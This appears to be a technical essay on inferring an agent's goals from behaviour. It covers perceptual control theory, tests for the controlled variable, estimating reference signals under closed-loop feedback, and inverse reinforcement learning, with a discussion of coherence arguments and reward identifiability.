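Willett and colleagues tested whether people fail simply because they look at the pen. They randomly assigned another 79 people to watch either the knot or the left-hand pen. Five of the 40 knot-watchers gave the right answer, compared with four of the 39 pen-watchers. They concluded that inattention wasn't the cause. That is a little strong for groups of this size, and the instruction only partly worked, since the knot-watchers said they had spent nearly as much time looking at the pen as at the knot. But if looking at the knot were all it took, far more than five of them should have succeeded.

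The researchers also simulated the person on the left with two feedback loops, one for the horizontal distance between knot and dot and one for the vertical distance. The model's only input is the recorded movement of the other person's pen, which pulls on the simulated knot. With its six parameters fitted, the model accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the real pen movements and drew almost the same kangaroos. (The best fit had the knot resting slightly off the dot, apparently because the person saw the board at an angle.) Nothing in the model represents a picture, so the drawing can be a pure side effect of controlling the knot.

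But the close fit doesn't show that the person was controlling the knot. If the two bands are alike, the left pen has to move as far as the right pen, in the opposite direction, to keep the knot still. Someone mirroring the other person would produce the same drawing, and "do the opposite" was one of the answers the researchers marked wrong. They reply that the model doesn't receive the other pen's position and so can't be copying it. This shows that the drawing can be produced without copying, but it is the instructions that settle what the person was doing here. Without them, an experimenter could swap in a thicker band on the left. A person controlling the knot would then move their pen less far, while a person mirroring the other pen would move it as far as before.

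Willett and colleagues accepted that the effect might occur only with rubber bands and suggested testing it on a computer. *Observers fail to detect that behavior is the control of perception* (Mansell, Curtis and Zink, 2019) reports such a test with 164 people in pairs. In each pair, an actor used a mouse to keep a dot in the centre of a circle while an observer watched. The disturbance to the dot followed the shape of an upside-down "hello" in joined-up writing, so the hand movements that cancelled it wrote "hello" the right way up on the screen. Most observers thought the actor had been asked to write "hello". The actors said they had been keeping the dot in the circle and were unaware of having written anything.

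In the university's press release, *Theories underpinning psychological practice 'wrong'* (Addelman, 2019), Mansell describes an "almost 100 percent contradiction" between actors and observers, and calls for a re-evaluation of the theories behind most psychological therapies and programmes to help people stop smoking. The experiment can't support so broad a conclusion, because the researchers chose a disturbance whose cancellation would spell a word, a side effect that is unusually easy to mistake for the goal. Both studies show that people can badly misread a goal from behaviour in full view, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory, where the most obvious result of an action is often the intended one.

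### The mind-reading program

In 1983, Marken published an experiment in which a computer carried out the test. A subject moved a joystick that shifted both a square and a diamond from side to side on a screen, while a separate random disturbance pushed each shape. The subject had to pick one shape and move it about at will, then switch to the other whenever a tone sounded. Since both shapes moved all the time, an onlooker couldn't tell by watching which one the subject meant to move.

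The program computed the square's stability factor, which is the expected variance of its position divided by the observed variance. (This inverts the ratio from step 4 and uses variances instead of distances.) The expected variance is the variance of the joystick plus the variance of the disturbance, so the factor should be about 1 if the hand doesn't respond to the disturbance. If the subject is controlling the square, the hand cancels some of the disturbance, so the observed variance falls and the factor rises. The factor doesn't become very large, because the subject keeps moving the square on purpose.

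Marken tested two subjects over seven periods each. The factor was between 1.20 and 2.01 in the periods when they were meant to be moving the square, and between 0.73 and 1.14 when they were meant to be moving the diamond. The switches were therefore visible in the factor, although not in the movements of the shapes.

Marken also ran a version of step 6 in which a subject moved the joystick without looking at the screen. The factor should then have stayed near 1, because nobody can correct a disturbance they can't see. It was between 0.92 and 1.10 in six of the seven periods, but in the last it was 1.26, above Marken's cut-off of about 1.2 for detecting control. Marken calculated that a reading that high should occur by chance about one time in twenty, so a single reading is weak evidence. The regular alternation after each tone is much stronger evidence.

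A later version runs in a web browser and shows three cartoon figures. The mouse moves all of them, each figure has its own disturbance, and the user silently picks one to steer around some obstacles. The program calculates how strongly each figure's position correlates with its disturbance over the latest 200 samples, and it marks a figure as the intended one when its correlation drops far enough below the other two. The test relies on the same missing correlation that defeats causal discovery, and the program can use it because it generated the disturbances and has a complete record of them.

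Marken compared the program with six human observers, who each had 20 attempts to spot which figure Marken was steering. They had to answer before the program did, which gave them about 20 seconds. Four observers did no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, while the other two were right about 65 per cent of the time. The sample is tiny, but these two results suggest that some people can do better than chance by eye. The program works best with practised users, since a clumsy one leaves too much of the disturbance uncorrected.

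### Where the test can go wrong

A disturbance can change too fast for the controller to counteract it. If the disturbance to Kennaway's controller swings smoothly back and forth f times a second, the ratio of observed to predicted effect is 2πf/√((2πf)² + k²). With a gain k of 100, the ratio is 0.06 at one swing a second, 0.53 at ten and 0.99 at a hundred. An experimenter who tested only at a hundred swings a second would wrongly conclude that the variable was not controlled.

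A disturbance can also be too strong. Suppose the boiler can warm the room by at most 15 degrees. Once the room would be below about 5 degrees without heating, each further degree of cold lowers its temperature by a full degree. Kennaway advises keeping disturbances within the speed and strength that the system can handle, because an observer can see control only when the system is able to exert it. This means starting with weak, slow disturbances and treating a failure under a violent one as inconclusive.

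Candidate variables are harder to tell apart when they rise and fall together. Marken studied a task in which people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down some way off to one side. They might have been controlling the vertical distance between the cursor and the target, or the angle of an imaginary line joining them. Moving the target up or down disturbs both variables at once, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Moving the target further to the side changes the angle that goes with a given vertical distance, but the participants couldn't oppose that change, so the usual comparison wasn't possible.

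Marken simulated both possibilities to see which one went wrong in the same way as the people did. The two participants tracked less accurately as the sideways gap widened. A model that controlled the angle reproduced 99 per cent of the variation in their accuracy across the gaps, compared with 51 per cent for a model that controlled distance. The distance model could match the decline if Marken gave it a blind zone that grew with the gap, but this took four extra parameters, and the model still matched the detailed hand movements less closely than the angle model did. This is a good way to separate correlated candidates, but it can only compare those for which somebody has built a working model.

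The test is also unreliable when several loops share one output. Suppose a boiler heats both the rooms and the hot water, and the water has priority. Someone who tests the room temperature while a bath is running will find that nothing opposes a drop in temperature, and will wrongly conclude that room temperature isn't controlled. Animals and people control many variables at once with the same muscles, and according to PCT they constantly adjust some references to control other variables. Marken therefore warns against ruling out a variable after one failed test.

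An agent may even change its goal because of the disturbance. Marken's example is a person who doesn't react when someone else is stand-offish. They may not care about intimacy, or they may want so little of it with the other person that there is nothing to correct. Marken suggests trying the opposite disturbance, friendliness, and seeing whether they back away. This is sensible, but if the experimenter can explain any failure by saying that the reference was different or has changed, no result will count against the hypothesis. The experimenter needs to say in advance which disturbances the person should oppose.

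Variables like intimacy or honesty are also difficult to measure. Marken concedes that the quantitative version of the test won't work on them, and proposes using ratings or cards with adjectives that people use to describe themselves. To find out whether someone is controlling for self-respect, Marken suggests slipping mildly disrespectful remarks into a conversation and watching for anger or contradiction. But nobody can calculate how far such a remark would have lowered the person's self-respect if they hadn't answered back, so the ratio has no denominator and the experimenter has to go back to interpreting behaviour by eye.

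Finally, the test can only keep or reject variables that someone has thought of. A variable that passes may only be closely related to the one the agent perceives, and Marken accepts it provisionally, until other disturbances have also failed to shift it. Researchers who study how people catch a ball, for example, have supported three different optical variables. Marken replies that the test is a set of principles rather than a recipe, and that much depends on the researcher's ingenuity. That may be true, but almost everyone who watched the film of the rubber bands could see the knot and never proposed it. An experimenter who studies an animal or a trained AI agent could just as easily miss the right variable.

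## Estimating the reference signal

An observer who has found the controlled variable still needs to estimate its reference to know the controller's goal. If the gain is high, the observer can average the variable over a long period. The heated room with a gain of 99 never strayed more than 0.15 degrees from its reference of 20. But at a gain of 1, the same room sat at 12.5 degrees in cold weather, so its average would be a poor estimate of the reference. A better estimate also uses the controller's output.

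### A line through the readings

The controller's rule is o = Gr − Gp, so plotting the output o against the perception p gives a straight line with slope −G and intercept Gr. Dividing the intercept by the gain G gives the reference r, which is also the perception at which the output is zero. Without noise, two readings are enough. At a gain of 1, the heater supplied 7.5 degrees when the room was at 12.5 and 5 degrees when it was at 15, so the slope is −1, the intercept is 20 and the reference is 20.

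When the gain is high, the reference is easier to estimate but the gain itself is harder to estimate. At a gain of 99, the two readings were 19.85 and 19.90 degrees. Either reading is close to the reference, but a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree can't measure the slope between them.

An integrating controller's output keeps changing until the error is gone, so the observer should plot the output's rate of change rather than the output itself. In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) accordingly take the reference to be the input at which the output stops changing.

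The observer can also look for the point of zero output directly, by supplying a disturbance that does the controller's work for it. Powers analysed an animal that gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever, on the assumption that it controls how fast food arrives. If the experimenter adds free pellets, a perfect controller will press just enough to make up the difference:

presses per minute = n × (reference rate − free pellets per minute).

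With a reference of 5 pellets a minute and 10 presses per pellet, the animal would press 50 times a minute if it had to earn all its food, 30 times if it got 2 free pellets a minute, and not at all if it got 5. Powers recommended using free food to measure the reference. The experimenter doesn't need to know the gain to use this method. An animal with a low gain would earn fewer than 5 pellets a minute when it had to work for all of them, so that rate would understate its reference. But it would still stop pressing when it got 5 free pellets a minute.

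Neither method can detect a constant bias in the output. Suppose the heater leaks b degrees of heat whatever the thermostat does. Then

o = G(r − p) + b = G(r + b/G − p).

With G = 10, r = 20 and b = 5, the intercept is 205 and the estimated reference is 20.5. A heater with no leak and its dial at 20.5 would produce the same readings. A biased sensor also shifts the estimate, by the full amount of its bias. The thermostat might also store its reference in different units, for example as 2 volts.

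An outside observer can recover only an effective reference, in the observer's own units, which combines the internal reference with any constant biases. This is enough to predict the room's temperature in any weather. But an effective reference can change without anyone touching the dial. If an engineer doubled the leaky heater's gain to 20, its effective reference would fall from 20.5 to 20.25. An observer who can change the gain therefore has one way to separate a reference from a bias in the output.

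### Noise inside the loop

Real agents are noisy. In most experiments, noise in the response scatters the points around the fitted line without tilting it. In a feedback loop it tilts the line as well, because the noise in the output feeds back into the perception. Let the reference be zero and let n be the agent's own noise, such as a tremor in the hand:

p = o + d
o = −Gp + n

Solving the two equations together gives

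p = (n + d)/(1 + G)
o = (n − Gd)/(1 + G).

If the noise and the disturbance are independent, a regression of output on perception, which finds the best-fitting straight line, will have the slope

−G + (1 + G) · var(n) / (var(n) + var(d)),

where var stands for variance. With a gain of 9 and equal variances, the slope is −4, so the observer would estimate less than half the true gain. If the disturbance never varies, the slope is +1. All the movement then comes from the agent's noise, which shifts output and perception by the same amount, and the regression has recovered the first equation, p = o + d. That is a fact about the environment, not about the agent. A longer recording would only make the wrong answer more precise.

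An error in the slope also produces an error in the estimated reference. If the reference is again 20 degrees and the unheated room would average 5, then at a gain of 9 the room averages 18.5 degrees and the heater supplies 13.5. The estimated reference is the temperature at which a line through that point reaches zero output. The correct slope of −9 gives 20 degrees, a slope of −4 gives 21.9, and a slope of +1 gives 5. An observer who had watched only in unchanging weather would find the slope of +1, and so would report the temperature of the unheated room as the thermostat's goal.

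The solution is to inject a disturbance that the observer knows and has chosen independently of the agent's noise. At a gain of 9, each extra unit of disturbance raises the perception by 0.1 on average and lowers the output by 0.9. Dividing −0.9 by 0.1 recovers the slope of −9. In general,

cov(o, d) / cov(p, d) = −G,

where cov stands for covariance. Statisticians call a variable used in this way an instrument. Other disturbances that nobody has measured make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as they are unrelated to the injected one. The test for the controlled variable already requires a known disturbance, so the same experiment can supply the instrument.

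Engineers call this problem closed-loop identification. They usually know the controller and want to learn about the machine it controls, while an observer of an agent may know the environment and want to learn about the controller. The mathematics is the same in both cases. Engineers often cannot open the loop by running the machine without its controller. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, point out that this may make the machine unstable, or be too dangerous or expensive. The control engineers Lennart Ljung and Paul Van den Hof helped develop the standard methods, which Abdalmoaty and Smith divide into direct, indirect and joint input-output approaches.

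A direct method fits the output to the perception as if there were no loop, as the regression above did. It can still work if the agent responds after a delay, because noise that arises now can't have affected an earlier perception. But if the noise drifts slowly, its present value is correlated with its past values, and the bias returns unless the observer models the drift correctly. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) lists the need for a correct noise model as a weakness of direct methods.

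An indirect method measures how the whole loop responds to an outside signal, then uses the known part of the loop to work out the rest. In the example, the perception moves by 0.1 per unit of disturbance. The observer knows this equals 1/(1 + G), so the gain is 9. A joint input-output method measures the responses of both perception and output and divides one by the other, as with the instrument. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) compared this ratio, which it calls an indirect estimate, with a direct estimate for a machine under feedback control. It found a significant bias only in the direct estimate.

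These guarantees are weaker for nonlinear systems, which include animals. According to the 2026 paper, fitting the loop's response to an outside signal gives the right answer in the long run for a linear system if the model can represent the system and the signal is varied enough. This holds whatever the pattern of the noise. In a nonlinear system, the same method reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

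An observer who can't measure the disturbance can still reduce the bias by making the disturbance large. If its standard deviation is ten times that of the noise, the slope in the example is −8.9. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) states more generally that the bias is small when the noise that feeds back contributes little to the measured input. A very large disturbance, though, may exceed what an animal can counteract.

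### References that move

So far the reference has been constant, but people can change theirs whenever they like. In a regression, a change in the reference has the same effect as output noise equal to that change times the gain. At a gain of 9, if the disturbance typically varies by 3 degrees, a reference that typically varies by a third of a degree changes the fitted slope from −9 to −4.

Powers dealt with this by recording the reference before the disturbance began. In one experiment, subjects held a cursor in "some other position" than the centre of the screen, and Powers noted where each put it. When the computer began to disturb the cursor, they kept it there as accurately as others had kept it in the centre. In another, a subject moved the cursor up and down in a slow rhythm of their own choosing. At first the control stick moved in the same rhythm as the cursor. Once the disturbance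 began, the stick moved irregularly while the cursor kept to the rhythm. Powers judged this match by eye, and the method depends on subjects keeping to the pattern they started with. But the experiments show that people can control to a reference the experimenter didn't set, even a moving one.

PCT implies that most references move, because each is the output of a higher loop. With two levels, the equations are

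r₁ = G₂(r₂ − p₂)
o = G₁(r₁ − p₁),

where level 2 is the higher one. Powers and colleagues give the example of someone at a front door, who moves an arm to press a button, presses the button to ring the bell and rings the bell so that Aunt Mary will open the door. Each higher perception combines several lower ones, and only the lowest loops produce muscle force. The levels they tentatively propose run from the intensity of a sensation up to principles and whole systems of ideas. Control engineers have less experience with such arrangements. Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, notes that they mostly work with single loops and seldom with hierarchies.

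Differences in speed can help separate the levels. Suppose a thermostat corrects for a draught within minutes, while the person in the room adjusts the dial every hour or two to stay comfortable. The dial rarely moves in any ten-minute period, so the observer can open a window briefly and estimate the thermostat's reference from a ten-minute record. Repeating this through the day might give 19, 20 and 22 degrees. The thermostat's reference is the output of the person's own loop, so the observer can plot these estimates against how warm the person feels to find the person's reference.

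This doesn't work if the two loops are about equally fast, because the lower reference will change during every record. The injected disturbance then also stops being a valid instrument. If the person feels the draught and turns up the dial, the estimated gain will include the person's response as well as the thermostat's.

The speeds do seem to differ in the nervous system. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, cite evidence that the stretch reflex can act within tens of milliseconds, whereas people take 100 to 150 milliseconds to correct a reaching movement after seeing the target jump. In a reprint of Bourbon and Powers's paper, Powers describes an experiment in which a slower process took over from a faster one. Marken and Powers reversed the effect of a handle on a cursor without warning. For about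 0.4 seconds, both the person and a single-loop model drove the cursor away from the target at an increasing rate. The person then regained control, but the model didn't until the researchers added a second loop that detected the runaway and reversed the first loop's action. The second loop changed the direction of the first loop's response, not its reference, so the result supports a hierarchy in general more than it supports PCT's particular version.

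A moving reference is also easy to confuse with an unmeasured disturbance. The perception in the simple loop is (Gr + d)/(1 + G). At a gain of 9, the room warms by 0.9 degrees whether someone turns the dial up by 1 degree or the weather adds 9 degrees. The temperature record can't distinguish the two cases, but a record of the heating can, because the heating rises by 0.9 degrees in the first case and falls by 8.1 in the second.

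But even with both records, an observer can't detect a disturbance that affects only the sensor. A candle that warms a thermostat's sensor by 1 degree has the same effect as turning the dial down by 1 degree. Similarly, when a person's behaviour changes, an observer may be unable to tell whether the person's goals or perception changed.

### Fitting the loop to people

Most attempts to estimate references in people use pursuit tracking, where a participant moves a handle or joystick to keep a cursor level with a moving target. Researchers assume that the perception is the cursor's position minus the target's. Bourbon and Powers fitted an integrating loop to a minute of one person's tracking. They estimated the reference as the average gap between cursor and target, which was −0.8 units on a screen 200 units high. They then adjusted the speed of response until the simulated cursor matched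 the real one as closely as possible. At the best fit, an error of 1 unit moved the cursor at 8.64 units a second.

They compared this loop with two other models. A "stimulus-response" model moved the handle by 0.89 units for every unit the target moved. A "cognitive" model simply replayed the target's movements from the first phase, on the assumption that the person had learned them perfectly. Bourbon and Powers then froze all three models and used them to predict what the person would do when the target changed speed at random, and when a hidden disturbance also moved the cursor. These were the correlations between each model's handle movements and the person's:

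| Model | Regular target | Target changes speed | Target changes speed and cursor is disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-response | 0.977 | 0.989 | 0.296 |
| Cognitive | 0.977 | 0.230 | 0.119 |
| Feedback loop | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.996 |

The prediction in the last column is impressive, because the loop had never been fitted to a disturbed cursor and the person had no practice with one. But the two rival models were weak. Bourbon and Powers built both themselves and ruled out any version that responded to the gap between cursor and target, because that would have made it a control system. The experiment shows that this person used feedback about the gap, but not that PCT describes that feedback better than other theories do.

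Engineers already had a more serious rival in Duane McRuer's crossover model, which they have used for decades to design aircraft controls. It also treats the person as part of a feedback loop. Jackson's *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model* describes the person and the machine together as acting like a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. People adapt to the machine so that the combination stays roughly the same. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people respond with a lag when their control sets an object's position, in proportion to the error when it sets the velocity, and with anticipation when it sets the acceleration. All three responses include a time delay. The parameters fitted to a person therefore describe that person with a particular machine, and could be different with another joystick.

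The loop that Bourbon and Powers fitted is close to the crossover model with the delay removed and a reference added. The usual crossover model defines the error as the gap on the screen, which assumes a reference of zero. The correlations in the table can't show whether adding a reference helps, because in an integrating loop a constant reference shifts the whole predicted record up or down after a brief start-up period, and such a shift doesn't affect the correlation. A reference of 50 would have produced almost the same correlations as one of −0.8.

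*Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (Parker, Tyson and colleagues, 2017) instead measured the distance between the simulated and real cursors, which does depend on the reference. Twenty people each completed 45 one-minute runs, the last 15 a week after the rest. The model had four parameters: the reference, the gain, a delay and a damping constant that made the output leak away. The researchers averaged each person's parameters over the first 15 runs and used the averages to simulate the other 30.

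With a person's own parameters, the simulated cursor differed from the real one by 2.05 per cent of the target's range in the same session and by 1.82 per cent a week later. With other people's parameters, the errors were 2.11 and 1.91 per cent. A model fitted to one person is therefore slightly better at simulating that person, but almost anyone's parameters work nearly as well. The researchers suggest that practised people end up doing the task in much the same way.

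The estimated references differed between people and were fairly consistent within each person, as one would expect if people have their own goals for where to hold the cursor. However, a joystick held slightly off centre, or a habit of seeing the cursor as a little higher than it is, would produce the same effective reference and could be just as consistent over a week.

Parker and colleagues also tested whether the parameters could predict the size of the model's error on a given run. Adding the reference to the other three parameters increased the share of variance explained by 4.8 percentage points, to 41.3 per cent. They concluded that models of motor control should include internal goals. But this analysis shows only that the model fitted better at some reference values than at others. To find out whether the reference is needed, they would have had to refit the model with the reference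 fixed at zero and compare the two versions' errors on new runs.

The other parameters are also hard to estimate. In their tracking demonstration, Powers and colleagues found that the model's error rose from 3.6 to 6 per cent when they changed the delay from about 133 milliseconds to zero, and they concluded that the delay was real. In the 2020 study, Parker and colleagues fitted models to 28 people at 60 different delays. With an irregular target, the fit was almost equally good at every delay from zero to 250 milliseconds, because the other parameters could compensate. The results probably differ because the targets moved at different speeds. The irregular targets in the 2020 study took about 40 seconds to complete a typical cycle, so the gap between cursor and target would have changed little in a tenth of a second. The demonstration was probably more demanding, since its tracking error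 was 10 per cent of the target's range, compared with about 3 per cent in the study.

The 2020 study also tested a model in which people aim the cursor at a point slightly ahead of the target, further ahead when the target is moving faster. With a smoothly repeating target, which people followed with a lag of only 54 milliseconds, this model fitted better than the standard one at delays above 170 milliseconds. If c is the cursor's position, t the target's position, v the target's velocity and K a constant, the error in this model is

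r − (c − t − Kv) = (r + Kv) − (c − t).

On the left, the reference is constant and the perception takes account of velocity. On the right, the perception is the gap between cursor and target, and the reference moves with the target's velocity. Both descriptions produce identical behaviour, so fitting them to tracking data cannot favour either one. If someone reports a moving reference, it may only be because they assumed too simple a perception.

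A good fit is therefore strong evidence of feedback but weak evidence of an internal reference. An experimenter could learn more by changing the reference on purpose. They could ask someone to keep the cursor 20 pixels below the target, then check whether the fitted reference shifts by 20 pixels while the gain, delay and damping stay the same. A fixed bias in the person's eyesight or joystick wouldn't shift on request. One could still describe the person as aligning the cursor with an imaginary point below the target, with a reference of zero, but the position of that point would then serve the same function as the reference.

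## Inferring a utility function from choices

A reference value shows where an agent holds one variable, but not how much a person would pay for a warmer room or whether they would risk a freezing night to avoid a stuffy one. An observer could predict both from the person's utility function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a method for inferring such a function from a record of behaviour. Control engineers call their version of the problem inverse optimal control. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function that would let them succeed at a task. A machine can instead copy an expert's actions, but Ng and Russell argued that a reward function is often a much shorter description of the same behaviour.

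### From choices to rewards

IRL starts with a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each step. The utility of a whole course of events is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

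The value of an action, Q, is the total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

The observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and watches what the agent does. To work backwards to the rewards, the observer also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The simplest is that the agent always takes the action with the highest value. A more forgiving one, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value:

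P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)), summed over all the available actions a′.

The larger β is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action. The observer then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most likely.

Suppose someone spends each winter evening with the boiler on, with the wood stove lit, or under a blanket in an unheated room. Over 100 evenings they choose the boiler 60 times, the stove 30 times and the blanket 10 times. None of these choices affects later evenings, so an action's value is its reward. Let β be 1. We can also set the blanket's reward to 0, because adding the same number to all three rewards doesn't change the choice probabilities.

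| Rewards for boiler, stove, blanket | Predicted evenings out of 100 | Likelihood relative to best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33, 33, 33 | 0.000000002 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 67, 24, 9 | 0.38 |
| 1.79, 1.10, 0 | 60, 30, 10 | 1 |

The best fit comes from the logarithms of the ratios, ln(60/10) = 1.79 and ln(30/10) = 1.10. If the observer had assumed that every choice was perfect, a single evening under the blanket would have meant that the blanket was at least as good as the boiler, and only equal rewards would have fitted the record.

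The rewards are more useful if the observer breaks them down into warmth and money. Say the boiler warms the room by 8 degrees for £2.20 of gas, and the stove warms it by 4 degrees for 90p of wood. If the reward is a for each degree minus b for each pound, the two figures above give a ≈ 0.5 and b ≈ 1, so this person will pay about 50p for a degree. If the price of gas doubles, the boiler's reward drops to about −0.4, and the formula predicts that the person will use the boiler on about 14 evenings in 100. The observer can make this prediction without ever having seen the person face that price, but could not make it from a reference of 20 degrees.

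Choices under risk reveal how far apart the utilities are. The sleeper who had to set a boiler at bedtime switched from low to high somewhere between a 0.3 and a 0.5 chance of a cold night. If an observer finds that the switch comes at 0.375, and fixes a comfortable room at 10 and a freezing one at 0, the two settings must be equally good at that point:

0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × s = 0.625 × 10,

where s is the utility of a stuffy room. This gives s = 4, the figure the example started with. The method does assume that the sleeper believes the forecast.

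### Why expect a utility function at all

A popular argument in AI safety, the coherence argument, concludes that capable agents will at least act as if they had a utility function. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. Unless an agent acts like a maximizer of expected utility, it is liable to choose strategies that are worse, by its own preferences, than others open to it.
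2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not choose such strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will act like maximizers of expected utility.

The first premise rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which has four conditions. For any two gambles, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent (completeness). If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must also prefer X to Z (transitivity), and it must prefer some mixture of X and Z to Y, and Y to some other mixture of them (continuity). Mixing each of two gambles with the same chance of a third must not change which of the two it prefers (independence).

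The theorem contains nothing about bad strategies, as EJT points out. People use money pumps to connect it to them. Someone who prefers the boiler to the stove, the stove to the blanket and the blanket to the boiler would pay a penny for each swap to the item they prefer. After three swaps, they would have the item they started with and three pence less.

EJT argues that no such money pump works against incomplete preferences. A person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. They aren't indifferent, because then they would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. A trader might get them to give up the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But they can prevent this by never taking something worse than an option they already turned down. If they know which trades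 are coming and their strict preferences are transitive, this rule never makes them act against their preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money pumps for the other three conditions, but these assume completeness.

This shows only that the threat of exploitation won't force capable agents to have complete preferences, not that their preferences will be incomplete. Incomplete preferences do matter for IRL, which gives every option a single number. If the person picks the egg over the album half the time, IRL will assign the two equal rewards and wrongly predict that adding a dollar to the egg would make the person choose it more often.

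The AI researcher Rohin Shah disputes the conclusion instead. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah shows that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if utilities can depend on the whole history of events. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible utility by doing whatever it was going to do. Even a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes such a function, so the conclusion doesn't rule out any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the point.

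Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments still matter for an agent that already has preferences and beliefs, because if these conflict, pressure to make them coherent will change what the agent does. This seems right, but it gives no reason to attribute preferences to the twitching robot.

A different reply is to count only simple utility functions. In the heating example, two numbers (the value of a degree and the value of a pound) cover every price and every stove. Shah's function seems to need a separate entry for each situation, and it predicts nothing about a new one. The description "it twitches" is as short as any utility function for the twitching robot, so a utility function adds nothing. The claim that capable agents have simple utility functions has content because it could be false, but it is an empirical claim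 rather than a theorem. Shah accepts a similar claim, that an agent that explicitly represents its utility function must have a fairly simple one, and expects this to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Even if an agent maximizes reward, its behaviour only partly determines its reward function. For example, any behaviour is optimal if every reward is zero. Ng and Russell recognized this problem, and early methods addressed it by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly what else about the reward function the behaviour leaves undetermined.

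One source of ambiguity is timing. Suppose fetching wood today costs someone 6 units of effort, and the fire it allows tomorrow is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3. Another reward function gives 3 for fetching the wood, nothing for the fire and −1 for each day the wood lies unburned. That would describe a person who enjoys collecting wood and burns it only to clear the pile. Yet both functions give every plan the same total, however long the wood waits, so no behaviour can separate them. In general, one can take any function Φ of the state and replace R with

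R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

because the added terms cancel from one step to the next. (Here Φ is 10 when there is wood in the house and 0 when there isn't.) Researchers call this potential shaping. It is harmless until the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.5, the first person would stop fetching wood, since −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, while the second would carry on.

The other source is chance. Damp wood catches 80 per cent of the time. If trying to light it is worth 4 on average, the person may value a fire at 5 and a failure at 0, or a fire at 0 and a failure at 20. Trying to light dry wood, which catches 95 per cent of the time, is then worth 4.75 in the first case and 1 in the second.

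Skalse and Abate proved that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward function up to these two changes and no others. The same is true of maximum causal entropy, a third standard model, in which the agent gives up some reward to keep its actions random. Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the observer collected the data. Perfectly optimal behaviour is less informative because it shows which policies are best but usually not how the others rank. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that such ambiguity comes from the model, so a better estimator won't remove it, and credits econometricians with an early version of the theorem in 2002.

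There is no guarantee in a new environment, even one that differs only slightly. Suppose a fire is worth −996 and a failure 4,004. Lighting the damp wood is still worth 4, but if the chance of catching rises from 80 to 81 per cent, its value falls to −46. Nobody has such preferences, and the theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that IRL usually transfers badly. But the observer dismisses these preferences based on knowledge of people, not on the data.

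Watching the same agent in several environments helps identify its utility function. If lighting the wood is worth 4 when it is damp and 4.75 when it is dry, a fire must be worth 5 and a failure 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments (ones with linearly independent transition matrices) guarantee transfer even when they don't identify the whole reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when agents respond to each other, an observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies may be unable to recover the exact reward, or even one that would lead to the same strategic behaviour.

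An agent's mistakes can be more informative than its successes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that are still learning what they like. In one model, they assume only that the learner's average shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by guessing that its latest action is the best one. But no method can reliably recover the rewards of the other actions, because the learner may almost stop taking them, and its behaviour then doesn't show how they compare. In the second model, the learner is Boltzmann-rational and its estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. It keeps taking worse actions at rates that reflect their value, so the observer can estimate the rewards from how often it takes each action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved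 bounds on the error of these estimates.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

Most of these results assume that the observer has the right behavioural model. Real people don't discount the future at a constant rate, for example, and they often avoid risks that the standard models predict they would take. Skalse and Abate therefore asked how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward function is also wrong. They measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1 that is close to zero only when acting on the inferred rewards would lose little of the true reward.

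An observer using the Boltzmann model can be wrong about β and still rank policies correctly, because a wrong β only rescales the rewards. If the observer only needs to find the best policy, it is enough for the agent to take the best action in each state more often than any other action. The assumption of perfect optimality allows no error. Under all three standard models, if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however slightly, the error in the inferred reward function can reach 0.5, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large.

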